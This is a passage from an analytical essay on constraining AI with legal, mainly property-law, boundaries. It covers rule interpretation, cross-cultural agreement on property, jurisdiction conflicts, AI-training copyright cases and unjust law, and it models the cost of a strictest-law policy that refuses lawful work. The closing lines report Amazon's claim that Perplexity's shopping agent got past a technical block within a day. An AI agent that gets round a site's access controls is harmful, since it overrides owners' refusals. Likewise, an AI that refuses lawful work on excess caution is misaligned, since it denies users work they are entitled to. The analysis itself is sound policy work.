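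Rewording a rule also reduced disagreement. One rule required a response to "respect" people's privacy, family and property rights, among other things. When a single model applied it using each of the twelve methods, the average disagreement was 0.345. Changing the rule to say that a response "must not infringe upon" these rights lowered this to 0.096. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

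This may support Shah's view that it is easier to learn what not to do, but less strongly than it appears to. Two rules about reducing risks to humanity improved even more, although they still told the AI what to do. Chatbot answers also rarely infringe anyone's property rights, so the twelve readings may have agreed because the new rule hardly ever applied. A more consistent reading is also not necessarily what the rule's author intended, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

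Somebody also has to choose the method of interpretation. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following AI should follow a law's words or its purpose, and they treat this as a design decision. The choice depends on values, but if developers make it openly and in advance, other people can criticise it. That is harder when an AI chooses a method afresh in each case.

### Understanding values without maximising them

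An AI can know enough about human values to interpret a rule without being trusted to maximise those values. This matters because maximising favours plans that the AI has overrated. Suppose an AI estimates how much people would value each of 1,000 equally good plans, and its estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of one point. Its estimate for a plan chosen at random will be wrong by about 0.8 points on average, but the plan with the highest estimate will seem about 3.2 points better than it is.

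When an AI decides whether a memorial truck counts as a vehicle, it uses what it knows about values to answer a narrow question, as it would if it were judging one plan. If it is unsure, it can usually keep the truck out and ask. An AI that maximises human values uses its estimates of those values to choose what the world should look like, so its mistakes can affect everything.

The difference is smaller if the AI is also searching for the best way to do its task, because it may then settle on an illegal plan without noticing that it is illegal. Legal limits still require the AI to know less about values, because it only has to know enough to tell permitted plans from forbidden ones.

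The objection therefore refutes the claim that an AI could interpret law with no knowledge of human values, but it does not show that the AI needs to know all of them.

### Simpler in what sense?

Claim 2 could mean that legal boundaries can be stated more briefly than values. This is true of the core of property law. "Do not take or damage other people's things without permission" is one sentence, and nobody has written a comparable sentence that covers everything people want. But the property rule is short because human readers already know what counts as damage and when permission is obvious. The full law, with its exceptions, precedents and standards, is very long and still relies partly on the reader's judgement.

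It could also mean that an AI can learn the boundaries from less data, but the evidence does not establish this. The bail study suggests that a few cues can be enough to predict one kind of repeated decision, but property disputes vary much more. To test the claim in general, researchers would have to compare how much data a model needs to predict legal rulings with how much it needs to predict people's preferences equally well. None of the experiments described here made that comparison. Nay's point that a trained model can apply a standard to new situations is a reason to train one, but it does not show that the training needs less data.

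The claim is strongest if "simpler" means easier to check, because testers can compare an AI's answers with court decisions, as Nay pointed out, and nothing similar exists for human values. The AI can also set out its legal argument for others to examine. O'Keefe and colleagues describe diagrams that connect each step of an argument to its conclusion, which researchers have used to analyse the rules on who owns wild animals. Checking is harder for legal standards, because reasonable people disagree about the right answer.

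The checkers also have to know the law. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports how three language models did on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They scored between 70 and 74 points on the knowledge test, where the examiners expected more than 90%, and failed the written judgment. Newer models may do better, but when a language model marked the answers, its results also differed substantially from those of the human judges. One of the judges warned that the work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". For now, legal boundaries are easier to check than values only if people with legal training do much of the checking.

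## Do countries agree enough about property?

Claim 2 is that legal boundaries are more widely shared than people's full values. This is true of property at a general level, because people in almost every society condemn taking or damaging other people's property. But countries differ over who counts as the owner, who may enter land, and how ownership passes. The lawyers who check an AI's answers about property usually know the law of one country, so their approval may not be reliable elsewhere.

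### Sixty societies

The broadest evidence of agreement comes from anthropology. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. For example, when two people want the same thing, they can avoid a fight by leaving it with whoever already has it. The theory predicts that every society will approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including respect for property.

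The researchers studied 60 societies from a large archive of anthropologists' descriptions of societies around the world. The archive's compilers had chosen these 60 to represent every region it covers. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. They extracted 3,460 paragraphs on ethics, norms and related subjects.

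Two of the authors read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. One of the seven, respecting property, included not stealing, not trespassing, and not damaging or using other people's things without permission. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that the first two had found relevant. Agreement between the two sets of codes was 0.58 overall and 0.75 for property, the highest of the seven, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The coders then resolved all their disagreements through discussion.

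Respect for property was also the most widespread of the seven values. 218 paragraphs, covering 54 of the 60 societies, described it as good. The only paragraph with a counterexample was about the Chuuk of Micronesia, among whom stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respecting property as good.

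The researchers found no relevant paragraph about the six remaining societies, so these societies are not counterexamples. Societies with more material in the archive tended to show more of the seven values, so the gaps probably come from sparse records.

The study provides much less evidence about the content of the rules. A paragraph that merely mentioned "property rights" counted as approval. Curry and colleagues also noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own things (men, women, children or chiefs) and in what they could own, which in some places included other people. They did not code these details, and could not measure how strongly a society held a value or which value it put first in a conflict.

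Their instructions on theft also contained the qualification "from your group at least". A society that condemned stealing from neighbours but praised raids on foreigners would have counted as respecting property. This is a serious gap for an AI, because many of the people it may harm are strangers to its owner.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to count words connected with each value. They built the word lists by hand and with a database of related words, and removed misleading entries. They left "own" off the property list, for instance, because it also appears in phrases such as "her own family". They again found most of the seven values in most societies, in every region. But a word count can't show whether two societies apply the same rule, and the two studies share an author and an archive.

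*Gods are watching and so what?*, an article on belief in supernatural punishment, lists systematically missing information and unrepresentative samples among the general weaknesses of research that codes ethnographic archives. The 60-society sample was chosen to be more representative, but it still lacks information that ethnographers never recorded.

### Children and other people's things

Experiments with children avoid some of these problems, because researchers can give the same task to children in different places. In 2014 the psychologist Philippe Rochat and colleagues reported on 176 children aged three and five in seven very different communities on three continents. Each child watched two identical dolls fight over an object and decided which doll should have it. Depending on the version, one doll had made the object, had touched it first, was more familiar with it or was poorer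 than the other doll.

Children everywhere chose most consistently when one doll had made the object, and agreed less about the other reasons. Some children in China liked to divide the object equally when they could, while children in Vanuatu and street children in Recife, Brazil, hardly ever did.

In 2019 the psychologist Patricia Kanngiesser and her colleagues studied children's behaviour rather than their opinions, with 152 children aged five to seven in four societies. Pairs of children shared an apparatus holding objects coloured to show which child owned them. When the other child was present, most children took only their own objects. When the other child was away, some children in every society still left the absent child's objects alone, but the proportion varied considerably between societies.

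Both experiments suggest that people learn the basic idea of ownership early and in very different circumstances. They also show differences among children too young to know about statutes. An AI could probably learn from almost any society that objects have owners, but it would need local knowledge to work out why a particular object belongs to one person and not another.

### The right that two treaties left out

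Bajgar and Horenovsky rely on agreement between governments, which they call an "overlapping consensus", a term from the philosopher John Rawls. One objection is that the overlap may be too small to be useful. They reply that it includes property, and that courts and police already make property protections precise and enforceable.

The history of human-rights treaties partly supports the claim that countries agree enough about property. The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 with no votes against and eight abstentions. The declaration includes a right to own property "alone as well as in association with others" and forbids arbitrary deprivation of it. The American and African regional human-rights treaties also protect property, as does the first protocol to the European one.

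The Declaration was not a binding treaty, however. In 1966 the UN adopted two treaties to turn the Declaration's principles into legal obligations, one on civil and political rights and the other on economic, social and cultural rights. Neither contains a general right to property. They protect some related interests, such as the home and authors' interests in their work, and forbid discrimination based on property.

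The drafters mostly accepted that some right to property existed, but they could not agree on its limits. Communist governments distinguished personal belongings from factories and farmland. Several other governments wanted to be free to redistribute land or nationalise foreign companies. Delegates argued over when a state could take property, how much compensation it owed, and whether national or international law should set the amount. In 1954 the UN Commission on Human Rights postponed the question indefinitely, and the final treaties did not include a right to property.

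The Declaration had succeeded partly because it was vague. "In association with others" could cover a married couple, a company or a collective farm. Bajgar and Horenovsky acknowledge the general problem by quoting the political theorist Richard Bellamy, who observes that charters use abstract language to promote agreement and leave disputes over substance for later. Bajgar and Horenovsky want courts to settle those disputes, but the governments negotiating the two treaties could not even agree on what to hand over to a court.

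This history is weaker evidence against a shared core than it seems. The delegates were arguing about what governments could take from owners, not whether one private person could break another's vase. Ordinary law can also protect a right well even when a human-rights document omits it. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms has no property clause, for example, but stealing a bicycle is still a crime there.

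This distinction makes it more plausible that governments could agree, as Bajgar and Horenovsky expect, on limits for a household robot. It helps less with an AI that a government uses to plan land reform or seize assets, because the old dispute over expropriation would then apply.

### Walking across a field

An AI that learned property law in one country would get some of it wrong in another. In most American states, a walker who crosses private land without the owner's consent trespasses, as the movers did in the Jacques' case. The rule varies even within the United States. In roughly half the states, hunters may enter rural land unless the owner has put up signs or otherwise told them to keep out.

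The Land Reform (Scotland) Act 2003 gives everyone a right to cross most land if they behave responsibly. The right does not cover buildings, the private area around a house, or fields where crops are growing. Sweden's constitution protects a similar right of public access. People there may also pick wild berries and usually camp for a night, as long as they do no damage and keep a reasonable distance from homes.

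A route planner trained on Wisconsin law would send walkers in Scotland miles around by road to avoid a moor they have a right to cross, while one trained on Scottish law would send walkers in Wisconsin across the Jacques' field, where they would be trespassing.

An AI that manages an estate could make a worse mistake if it learned in Wisconsin that owners may exclude anyone they like, and then put up "Keep out" signs on a Scottish hillside. The 2003 Act forbids owners to put up signs mainly to deter people from using their right of access. A walker who is unsure of the law can safely stay off the land, but the owner's AI can break the law by trying to keep people out.

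Scotland's right to cross land would not allow the gardening robot to take its short cut across the lawn. The right excludes private gardens and generally excludes motor vehicles, and a court might well count the robot as a motor vehicle. An AI that learned only that people may cross land in Scotland would miss both limits.

### A stolen bicycle

Suppose someone steals a bicycle and sells it to a buyer who honestly believes the seller owns it. The original owner and the buyer are both innocent and both claim the bicycle, but the law can award it to only one of them.

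If a thief sells a stolen bicycle to an honest buyer, English law generally favours the original owner, because the thief cannot pass on ownership he does not have. The owner can claim the bicycle from the buyer, but normally only if she sues within six years of the purchase. Italy's Civil Code favours the buyer. He becomes the owner when he receives the bicycle, provided he acts in good faith and under a transaction that would normally transfer ownership, such as a sale. The rule covers stolen goods, but not things that have a public register, such as cars.

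If the original owner and the buyer both ask a repair shop in Milan for the bicycle, an AI trained on English law would give it to the original owner and so deprive the buyer of his property. An AI trained on Italian law and running a second-hand shop in London might buy the bicycle from the buyer and resell it. The shop could then owe the original owner the bicycle's value, even if nobody there knew about the theft.

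Both legal systems respect property and punish thieves, so a study like the one by Curry and colleagues would count them as agreeing, even though they disagree about who owns the bicycle.

### Farmland in China

In China, private people and companies cannot own land. The state owns urban land, and rural collectives own most farmland. People and companies can hold rights to use land for a period and can own the buildings on it. Rights to use land for urban housing last up to 70 years and renew automatically. Rural households hold long-term rights to plots of their collective's farmland.

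Suppose an AI trained on American law has to get the owner's permission to lay a cable across a Chinese rice field. It might correctly get consent from the collective that owns the field but overlook the household whose crop the work will destroy. It might also offer to buy the field outright for a private client, even though no private client can buy it.

An AI trained on Chinese law would make the opposite mistakes in Iowa. It might assume that a public body owns the farmer's land and ask the county for permission that only the farmer can give. It might also tell a client that nobody can sell the land, only the right to use it for a number of years.

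Someone walking past the rice field only needs to know to keep off it, as Merrill and Smith argued, because trampling the crop is wrong in both countries. An AI that only has to avoid damaging property therefore needs to know less local law than one that buys, sells, manages or returns it.

### Which country's law?

Courts have their own rules, known as conflict of laws, for deciding which country's law applies to a dispute. For land, it is usually the law of the place where the land lies. This is because land cannot move, only the local state can register a new owner or evict someone, and everyone who deals with a piece of land needs the same answer about who owns it. A robot that works outdoors can use a map to find which country's law governs rights in the land it is on.

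Movable things are harder because courts commonly apply the law of the place where the thing was when it was sold or otherwise transferred. The English High Court did this in 1980 in *Winkworth v. Christie Manson & Woods*. Thieves had taken works of art from a house in England, and a buyer in Italy had bought them and sent them to London for auction. The court held that Italian law decided whether he had become the owner, although the theft had happened in England and the works were back there. To work out who owns an object in a London saleroom, an AI therefore has to know where the object was when it was transferred.

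It can be unclear where an online act takes place, and so which country's law applies. Suppose a user in Toronto asks an AI agent to tidy a shared folder, and the agent deletes drawings that belong to a designer in Nairobi. The agent was built by a company in California and runs on a server in Ireland, and copies of the drawings were on machines in several countries. Legal systems also differ over whether a person can own a digital file, so the choice of country may determine whether property law protects the designer or she has to rely on copyright, contract or another area of law.

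Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law an AI might follow. Applied to the folder, each has drawbacks:

- **Where the AI operates:** this works for a robot in a garden, but the agent's work touches several countries at once.
- **Where the servers are:** Irish law would apply, although the user and the designer may not know that Ireland is involved, and the company could change the law by moving its data.
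- **Where the developer, deployer or user is:** these places are easier to identify, but the designer would then depend on the law of a country she may have no connection with.
- **Where the affected people are:** this would give the designer the protection she expects, but the agent may not know where she lives, and one deletion could affect people in twenty countries.

Another question is whether legislators, courts, developers or users should have the authority to choose which law applies. An agreement between the company and its user may name the applicable law, but it cannot bind the designer, who never signed it.

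Kolt and colleagues suggest that an AI could work out which law applies from location data, information about the user and any relevant agreement. It could then look up the rules in a regularly updated collection of national laws. They want developers to test whether systems choose the right jurisdiction. This is a separate skill from knowing the law, since an agent could answer questions about Kenyan property law correctly without noticing that the designer is in Kenya.

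### Three policies compared

A developer might try to avoid the choice by giving an AI the same limits everywhere. Bajgar and Horenovsky mention that, since negative rights only require an AI to refrain from things, it can avoid any behaviour that might count as a violation anywhere within their proposed international system. They would also let regional bodies interpret rights somewhat differently, and judge an AI by the decisions that apply where it works. An AI that avoided every possible violation would therefore often be stricter than its own region requires.

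In an invented example, an AI considers the same 100 useful actions in each of three countries, for a total of 300 decisions. Ten of the actions, such as taking a stranger's bicycle, are unlawful in all three countries. Each country also forbids ten actions that the other two allow. The first forbids ten kinds of short cut across open land, the second ten ways of reselling goods, and the third ten kinds of land sale. The remaining 60 actions are lawful in all three.

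| Policy | Lawful actions refused | Unlawful actions taken |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the local law | 0 | 0 |
| Obey the local law, but pick the wrong country 10% of the time | 3 | 3 |
| Obey the strictest law anywhere | 60 | 0 |
| Obey only the rules all three share | 0 | 30 |

An AI that follows the strictest-law policy refuses 40 actions in each country when only 20 are unlawful there, so it also refuses a quarter of the lawful ones. The problem grows with each country added. If each new country forbade ten further actions of its own, nine countries would together forbid all 100. Real prohibitions overlap more than this, but an AI that followed the strictest rule on every subject in nearly 200 countries would still refuse a great deal of ordinary work.

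The shared-rules policy protects too little, because it allows ten unlawful actions in each country, half of what local law forbids. It also becomes weaker as more countries join, because the shared list leaves out any action that even one country permits.

Obeying the local law looks best, but only if the AI knows where it is acting, in the legal sense. When it picks the wrong country, it refuses ten lawful actions in every hundred and takes ten unlawful ones. How much that matters depends on the harm. Count each refused lawful action as a cost of 1 and each unlawful action as a cost of V, and let e be the share of decisions in which the AI picks the wrong country. The total costs are then:

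- local law: 30e(1 + V)
- strictest law: 60
- shared rules: 30V

Following the strictest law leads to a smaller loss than following the local law when V is above 19 if the error rate e is 10%, and above 199 if e is 1%. Following shared rules does better than following the local law only when the loss from an unlawful action is very small, below about 0.11 if e is 10% and lower still if e is 1%.

A developer could therefore vary the policy with the stakes. An agent that is unsure which country's law applies could follow the strictest plausible law before it demolishes a building or deletes the only copy of somebody's work. For a short walk across a moor, it could follow its best guess about the local rule. The shared rules would still serve as a minimum when the agent has no idea where it is, because it can apply them without knowing the country.

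This arithmetic is correct only if refusing to act is always lawful. It isn't, so the strictest policy is less safe than it looks. Suppose the AI at the repair shop does not know whether the stolen bicycle was last sold in England or Italy. If it gives the bicycle to either the original owner or the buyer, it may wrong the other, and keeping it from both permanently would certainly wrong one of them. Neither country's law is stricter here, because each protects one person by denying the other's claim. The AI can lock the bicycle away for a few days, tell both people why, and ask someone with authority to decide.

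## What should an AI respect when ownership is disputed or unjust?

The repair shop's AI could lock the bicycle away because somebody with authority would soon decide whose it was. Other conflicts over property are harder:

- Two parties may claim the same right under the same law, with no final ruling between them.
- Courts may reject a claim that they later accept.
- Everyone may agree who the legal owner is, although the law that makes him the owner is unjust.

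### May an AI company copy a book without asking?

AI companies are themselves in a large dispute over who holds a right. Copyright lets authors control the copying of their work, and authors say that companies need permission to train AI on their books. The companies say that they don't need permission because their copying falls under fair use, an exception in American law. Judges deciding whether copying is fair use weigh its purpose, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market. Copying that serves a new purpose, which lawyers call "transformative", is more likely to qualify.

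According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and bought millions of printed books, which it scanned and then discarded. Judge William Alsup held that training on the books and scanning the bought ones were fair use, but keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. He did not have to decide whether Anthropic's chatbot could lawfully give users copies of the books, because the authors who sued had not alleged that it did.

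Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The Straits Times' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.9 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*, whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars, reports that a judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The deal covers more than 480,000 works and pays roughly $3,100 for each before legal fees. Some authors and publishers opted out and are still suing.

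Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court also ruled for an AI company, in *Kadrey v. Meta*. But he expected training without permission to be illegal in many circumstances because AI could flood the market with competing works, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). Meta won because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of this effect. An AI that learned only from outcomes would see that developers won both cases but not that the judges disagreed.

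On 29 September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time, in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*. ROSS had trained a legal search engine using summaries written by a competitor's editors. According to the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*, the court rejected ROSS's fair use defense, partly because ROSS could have used the freely available court opinions. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the judges wrote. The gardening robot's short cut across the lawn is unjustified for much the same reason. However, the judges distinguished ROSS's tool from chatbots because it could not generate original text.

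The judges also disagree about what counts as harm. Authors could sell licences for AI training, so a company that trains without one may have cost them a fee. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) reports that the appeals court counted this lost market against ROSS, while the two California judges refused to count it. Chhabria thought the argument circular where the use is transformative, because the author has lost a fee only if the company needed a licence. An AI that measures harm by property rights has the same problem whenever the right itself is disputed, because it has to assume who holds the right before it can judge whether anyone was harmed.

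The question remains open in the United States. In early November, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported that publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling on OpenAI's fair-use defence.

The European Union instead lets companies copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access and the right-holder has not opted out. A right-holder who says nothing therefore allows the copying, whereas a stranger needs a landowner's permission to cross her field. In November 2025 a Munich court held that this copyright exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised.

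*Like Company v Google*, which a Hungarian publisher brought over Google's Gemini chatbot, is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, he thinks a copyright exception generally covers training, but a chatbot's answers may still infringe a publisher's rights if the chatbot gets round a paywall or reuses an article's wording so recognisably that users no longer need the original. Anyone may still use the facts in the article. His opinion does not bind the court, and on 30 November Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026) still described its adoption as uncertain.

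In *AI Cannot Build Its News Services at Journalism’s Expense* (2026), the European Publishers Council asks how publishers can enforce their rights without knowing what AI companies have used.

Suppose a client asks an AI agent to collect news articles for training a small model. The agent cannot know who will win the copyright cases over AI training, but it can look for conditions that recur in rulings favourable to developers. One is lawful access. Alsup did not excuse the pirated library, and the EU exception requires lawful access. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* describes an interim Indian ruling for OpenAI with the same requirement. Chhabria, however, ruled for Meta even though it too had used pirated books. The agent can still stay away from pirate sites, leave paywalls alone and respect opt-outs without much difficulty. If American publishers eventually win, it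 may still have wronged them.

It also matters who teaches the agent the law. After the settlement, a lawyer for Anthropic said the ruling on training "remains the law today", although one trial judge's decision does not bind other courts. Bajgar and Horenovsky expect companies to supply most of the examples from which an AI learns its limits, so in disputes over AI training, those companies would be labelling cases in which they have a stake.

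### The gardens on Mer

The Meriam people of the Murray Islands, off northern Australia, grew food in family gardens with known boundaries, and their customary law forbade people to touch what was not theirs. The colony of Queensland annexed the islands in 1879. In 1982 Eddie Mabo and four other islanders sued for recognition of their rights to the land. Queensland answered that annexation had made the Crown, meaning the state, the absolute owner of the land.

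In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)*, on 3 June 1992, the High Court of Australia rejected that answer by six votes to one. The majority held that the Crown had gained the power to govern the islands and grant land there, but had not automatically become the owner of land that people already occupied, so the Meriam people's title had survived.

A model trained shortly before the judgment would have learned different things from different sources:

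| Source available in 1991 | What it suggested about the gardens |
|---|---|
| Queensland's land law | The Crown owns them |
| *Milirrpum v Nabalco*, a ruling of 1971 from the Northern Territory | Australian courts do not enforce Indigenous title, even where people prove that they have a system of land law |
| American and Canadian cases | Indigenous title can survive colonisation |
| Daily life on the islands | Each garden belongs to a family, and others keep off |
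| The pending lawsuit | Somebody seriously disputes the Crown's claim |

A model trained only on Australian statutes and judgments would probably have treated the gardens as government land. It might have predicted most Australian court decisions correctly until the ruling. But it would have been wrong about who held title even before 1992, because the High Court held that the islanders' title had existed all along.

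Most claims that courts reject never succeed later, so an AI cannot treat them all as valid. But it can notice that people are using the land, that their neighbours recognise the boundaries and that a case is pending. These are good reasons not to do anything irreversible.

Irreversible acts can defeat a later claim. Native title in Australia depends on a continuing connection with the land under traditional laws and customs. In 2002 the High Court rejected a claim by the Yorta Yorta people because the trial judge had found that their ancestors stopped observing those laws and customs in the nineteenth century, after settlers had taken much of their land. If an AI had cleared the Meriam gardens in 1980 on a lawful government order, it could have weakened the claim that the court later upheld.

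### When the law itself is the wrong

Slavery is an obvious example of clear title under an unjust law. Slaveholders in the American South had bills of sale, and courts enforced them. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected slaveholders' property. An AI checking for disputes over title would usually have found none. Under the penalty formula for property rights, helping a woman escape would have counted as interfering with her owner's property without his consent. Her own consent would not have mattered, because the law treated her as property.

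Doing nothing could also be illegal. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required citizens to help capture people who had escaped slavery if officials called on them. Anyone who helped someone escape faced a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in prison. Even abolition could favour the owners. When Britain ended slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it paid £20 million in compensation to slaveholders and none to the people they had enslaved.

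Bajgar and Horenovsky want legislators and judges to be able to overrule obsolete sources, so that AI systems do not stay locked into nineteenth-century norms. An AI that predicted a modern court's rulings would refuse to help a slaveholder, but one that predicted the rulings of a South Carolina court in 1850 would have had no reason to refuse, because that court would have approved of slavery. The protection therefore comes from choosing a good court, and predicting its rulings adds nothing to it.

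A minimum international standard would help where a national legal system fails, and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights already condemns slavery. An AI could also distinguish between taking property and helping an owner enforce his claim. For example, it could refuse to track down someone who had escaped slavery, even if it would not seize anything from the slaveholder. Refusing would not free anyone, but the slaveholder would have to search without the AI's help.

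Letting an AI decide which laws are too unjust to serve creates a problem for the proposal, because developers then have to give the AI moral judgement, and people will disagree about how it uses that judgement. Limiting such refusals to a short list of grave wrongs, such as slavery and torture, reduces the problem, but the AI will then serve unjust laws that are not on the list.

### Shared pastures and homes without title

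Some property arrangements are accepted and fair, but knowing who owns the thing does not settle what each person may do with it. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that jointly manage pastures, fisheries and water. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 lets each villager send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as he can feed through the winter. Suppose a farmer has hay for five cows and asks an AI to move six to the pasture. He has a right to use the pasture, but the sixth cow would take grass that belongs to the others.

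Ostrom also described how about a hundred fishers at Alanya in Turkey shared the good fishing spots. They listed the spots, drew lots for them each September and moved along by one spot each day, so that everyone had a turn at the best ones. An AI steering a licensed boat might find a good spot empty at dawn and take it. Nobody owns that part of the sea, but the rotation assigns the spot to a particular fisher for the day. To learn this, the AI would have to read the local list or ask.

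Informal settlements separate title from use more sharply, because an outsider may hold the title. In 1981 about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the edge of Buenos Aires. They believed it belonged to the state, but it had private owners. The government later passed a law to buy the land for the families, but only some owners accepted the compensation. Others went to court, so for years some families had titles while neighbours in similar houses did not. The economists Sebastian Galiani and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that families with titles invested more in their houses and their children's education.

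An AI that used the land register to find abandoned structures would have protected some of these homes and treated others as the landowner's discarded property. Some legal systems prevent this mistake without giving occupiers ownership. South Africa's constitution forbids anyone to evict people from their home, or demolish it, unless a court has considered all the relevant circumstances and ordered it. An AI working there needs to know whether someone lives in a building as well as who owns the land.

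### Protection for those who own something

The families in Buenos Aires illustrate a broader objection, that a property boundary protects people in proportion to what they own. According to the *World Inequality Report 2022*, the poorest half of the world's adults hold about 2% of all wealth.

How serious this is depends on whether a property rule or a liability rule protects the owner. Under a property rule, a woman who owns one old bicycle can refuse a millionaire, just as the Jacques could refuse a company. She has fewer things to protect, but her refusal counts as much as his. Under a liability rule, each harm is weighted by its price, so the poor lose much more.

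Imagine that an AI controls a floodgate and has to let water into one of two evacuated areas. One contains a warehouse with $2 million of goods. In the other, 800 people live in 200 shacks, each worth $1,000 including its contents. If the AI minimizes the dollar value of the damage, it will flood the shacks, which costs only $200,000 but leaves 800 people homeless. If it also ignores homes without registered title, it will give the shacks even less weight.

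Property rights protect animals and future people even less. The law protects a farmer's cow mainly as the farmer's property, so if he consents to harming it, cruelty laws are the main remaining legal limit. People who are not yet born own nothing and cannot consent.

Defenders of legal boundaries can reply that property is only one of the rights an AI should respect. Bajgar and Horenovsky also include life and security of the person, which do not depend on wealth. These rights cover the worst cases, since they forbid the AI to drown the people in the shacks to save the warehouse. They do not settle the floodgate example, in which everyone has already left and only homes are at stake. A designer could give every family's home the same weight whatever its price, but that choice would not come from the law of damages.

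The same reply leaves out animals and future people, at least for now. Bajgar and Horenovsky say they do not mean to exclude them permanently and would allow their rights to be added once there is consensus. But neither group can help form that consensus, so both have to rely on living people to speak for them, some of whom profit from the present rules.

Another reply is that courts and legislatures can correct unjust law, and that an AI should follow the correction. *Mabo* supports this, because once the High Court had ruled, developers could have updated a model within days, probably faster than officials could have changed their habits. But the ruling came 113 years after annexation and ten years after the lawsuit began, and Eddie Mabo died less than five months before it. An AI that follows the law would not protect people from an unjust one until someone had the time, money and evidence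 to change it.

### Who gains if an AI leaves things alone?

The remaining reply is that an AI can safely leave disputed things alone. This is sensible for short disputes, but it favours whoever has the thing. The following inequality is an illustration of when waiting does less expected harm than handing the thing over:

p · L > (1 − p) · D

where:

- p is the probability that the present holder is the rightful owner;
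- L is what the holder would lose if the AI wrongly handed the thing over;
- D is what the other claimant would lose, if the claim is good, while the AI waits.

Suppose one family lives on a farm and another says that officials took the land from it. An AI manages the land for a trust and thinks each claim is equally likely to be right. Handing the farm over wrongly would cost the present family $60,000, while each year of waiting costs a rightful claimant $3,000. If a court will decide within a year, the AI should wait, because the expected cost is $30,000 for handing the farm over now and at most $1,500 for waiting. Waiting would do more harm if nobody were going to decide for more than 20 years.

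The inequality also reproduces the law's faults. If p is the probability that a court would favour the holder, it was close to 1 for a slaveholder in 1850 and high for Queensland in 1991. In both cases, the AI would have kept waiting unless the other side stood to lose far more than the holder.

Waiting can also change who legally owns the property. If an AI manages a strip of land for someone who does not own it and waits, the true owner may lose the strip through adverse possession, as the Jacques once lost some of their property.

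In the copyright dispute, it is unclear what leaving things alone would mean. For authors, it means that companies do not copy books until the courts have ruled, while for companies that have already trained their models, it means that they may keep using those models. The Delhi High Court refused to restrain OpenAI before trial, partly because the news agency that sued had not shown economic harm. This preserved the existing situation, which suited OpenAI.

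A better default is to keep a later correction possible. An AI managing the farm could refuse to sell it, to demolish the house or to clear the crops. It could keep records for both families, tell each about the other's claim, and set the rent aside for whoever wins. It should also ask the trust to take the matter to court by a fixed date, because the family without the land may not be able to afford a lawsuit.

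## What happens when no law covers the action?

Property law already covers many actions that nobody foresaw. If a robot breaks a neighbour's window with a laser, no new law about lasers is needed, because the duty not to interfere with other people's property applies whatever the tool. Gaps appear when it is unclear whether an action interferes with anyone's property, whose permission it needs, or whether anyone owns the thing it affects. Aircraft, email and AI shopping agents have all produced such gaps.

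### Bombers over a chicken farm

In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the US Supreme Court rejected the maxim that a landowner also owns the space above the land. Thomas and Tinie Causby raised chickens on 2.8 acres beside an airport near Greensboro, North Carolina. In 1942 military aircraft, including heavy bombers, began using the airport, and their approach path passed 67 feet above the Causbys' house. On some days six to ten frightened chickens died flying into the walls. The couple lost about 150 birds and gave up the business.

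The court held that the maxim "has no place in the modern world", but that landowners still own at least as much of the air as they can occupy or use together with the land. If government flights are so low and frequent that they directly interfere with the use of the land, the government has taken part of the owner's property, and the Constitution requires it to pay.

An AI that had learned the maxim would have grounded every aircraft. One that had learned the newer statutes might have made the opposite mistake, because Congress had opened the higher airspace to the public in 1926 and the aviation authority had approved the approach path.

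### Is a server like a lawn or a vase?

*Intel v. Hamidi* was about whether sending an email can count as trespassing on a computer. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six messages criticising the company's treatment of its staff to as many as 35,000 employees. He did not break into anything, and he removed people from his list if they asked. But he ignored Intel's demand to stop and got round its attempts to block him.

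In 2003 the Supreme Court of California ruled for Hamidi by four votes to three. It held that interfering with movable property is a trespass only if it harms the property or the owner's use of it. The emails had neither damaged nor slowed the computers. Employees had lost time reading the emails, but the majority attributed that to their content.

Some of Intel's supporters wanted the court to treat a server like land, so that Intel could exclude unwanted messages without proving damage. Hamidi trespassed if a server is like the neighbour's lawn, but not if it is like a vase that somebody picks up and puts back. The majority refused to extend the rule for land, partly because it feared doing so would make the internet less open.

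### An AI shopper with only one permission

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise the company's AI products in its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports Amazon's claim that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update that got past it.

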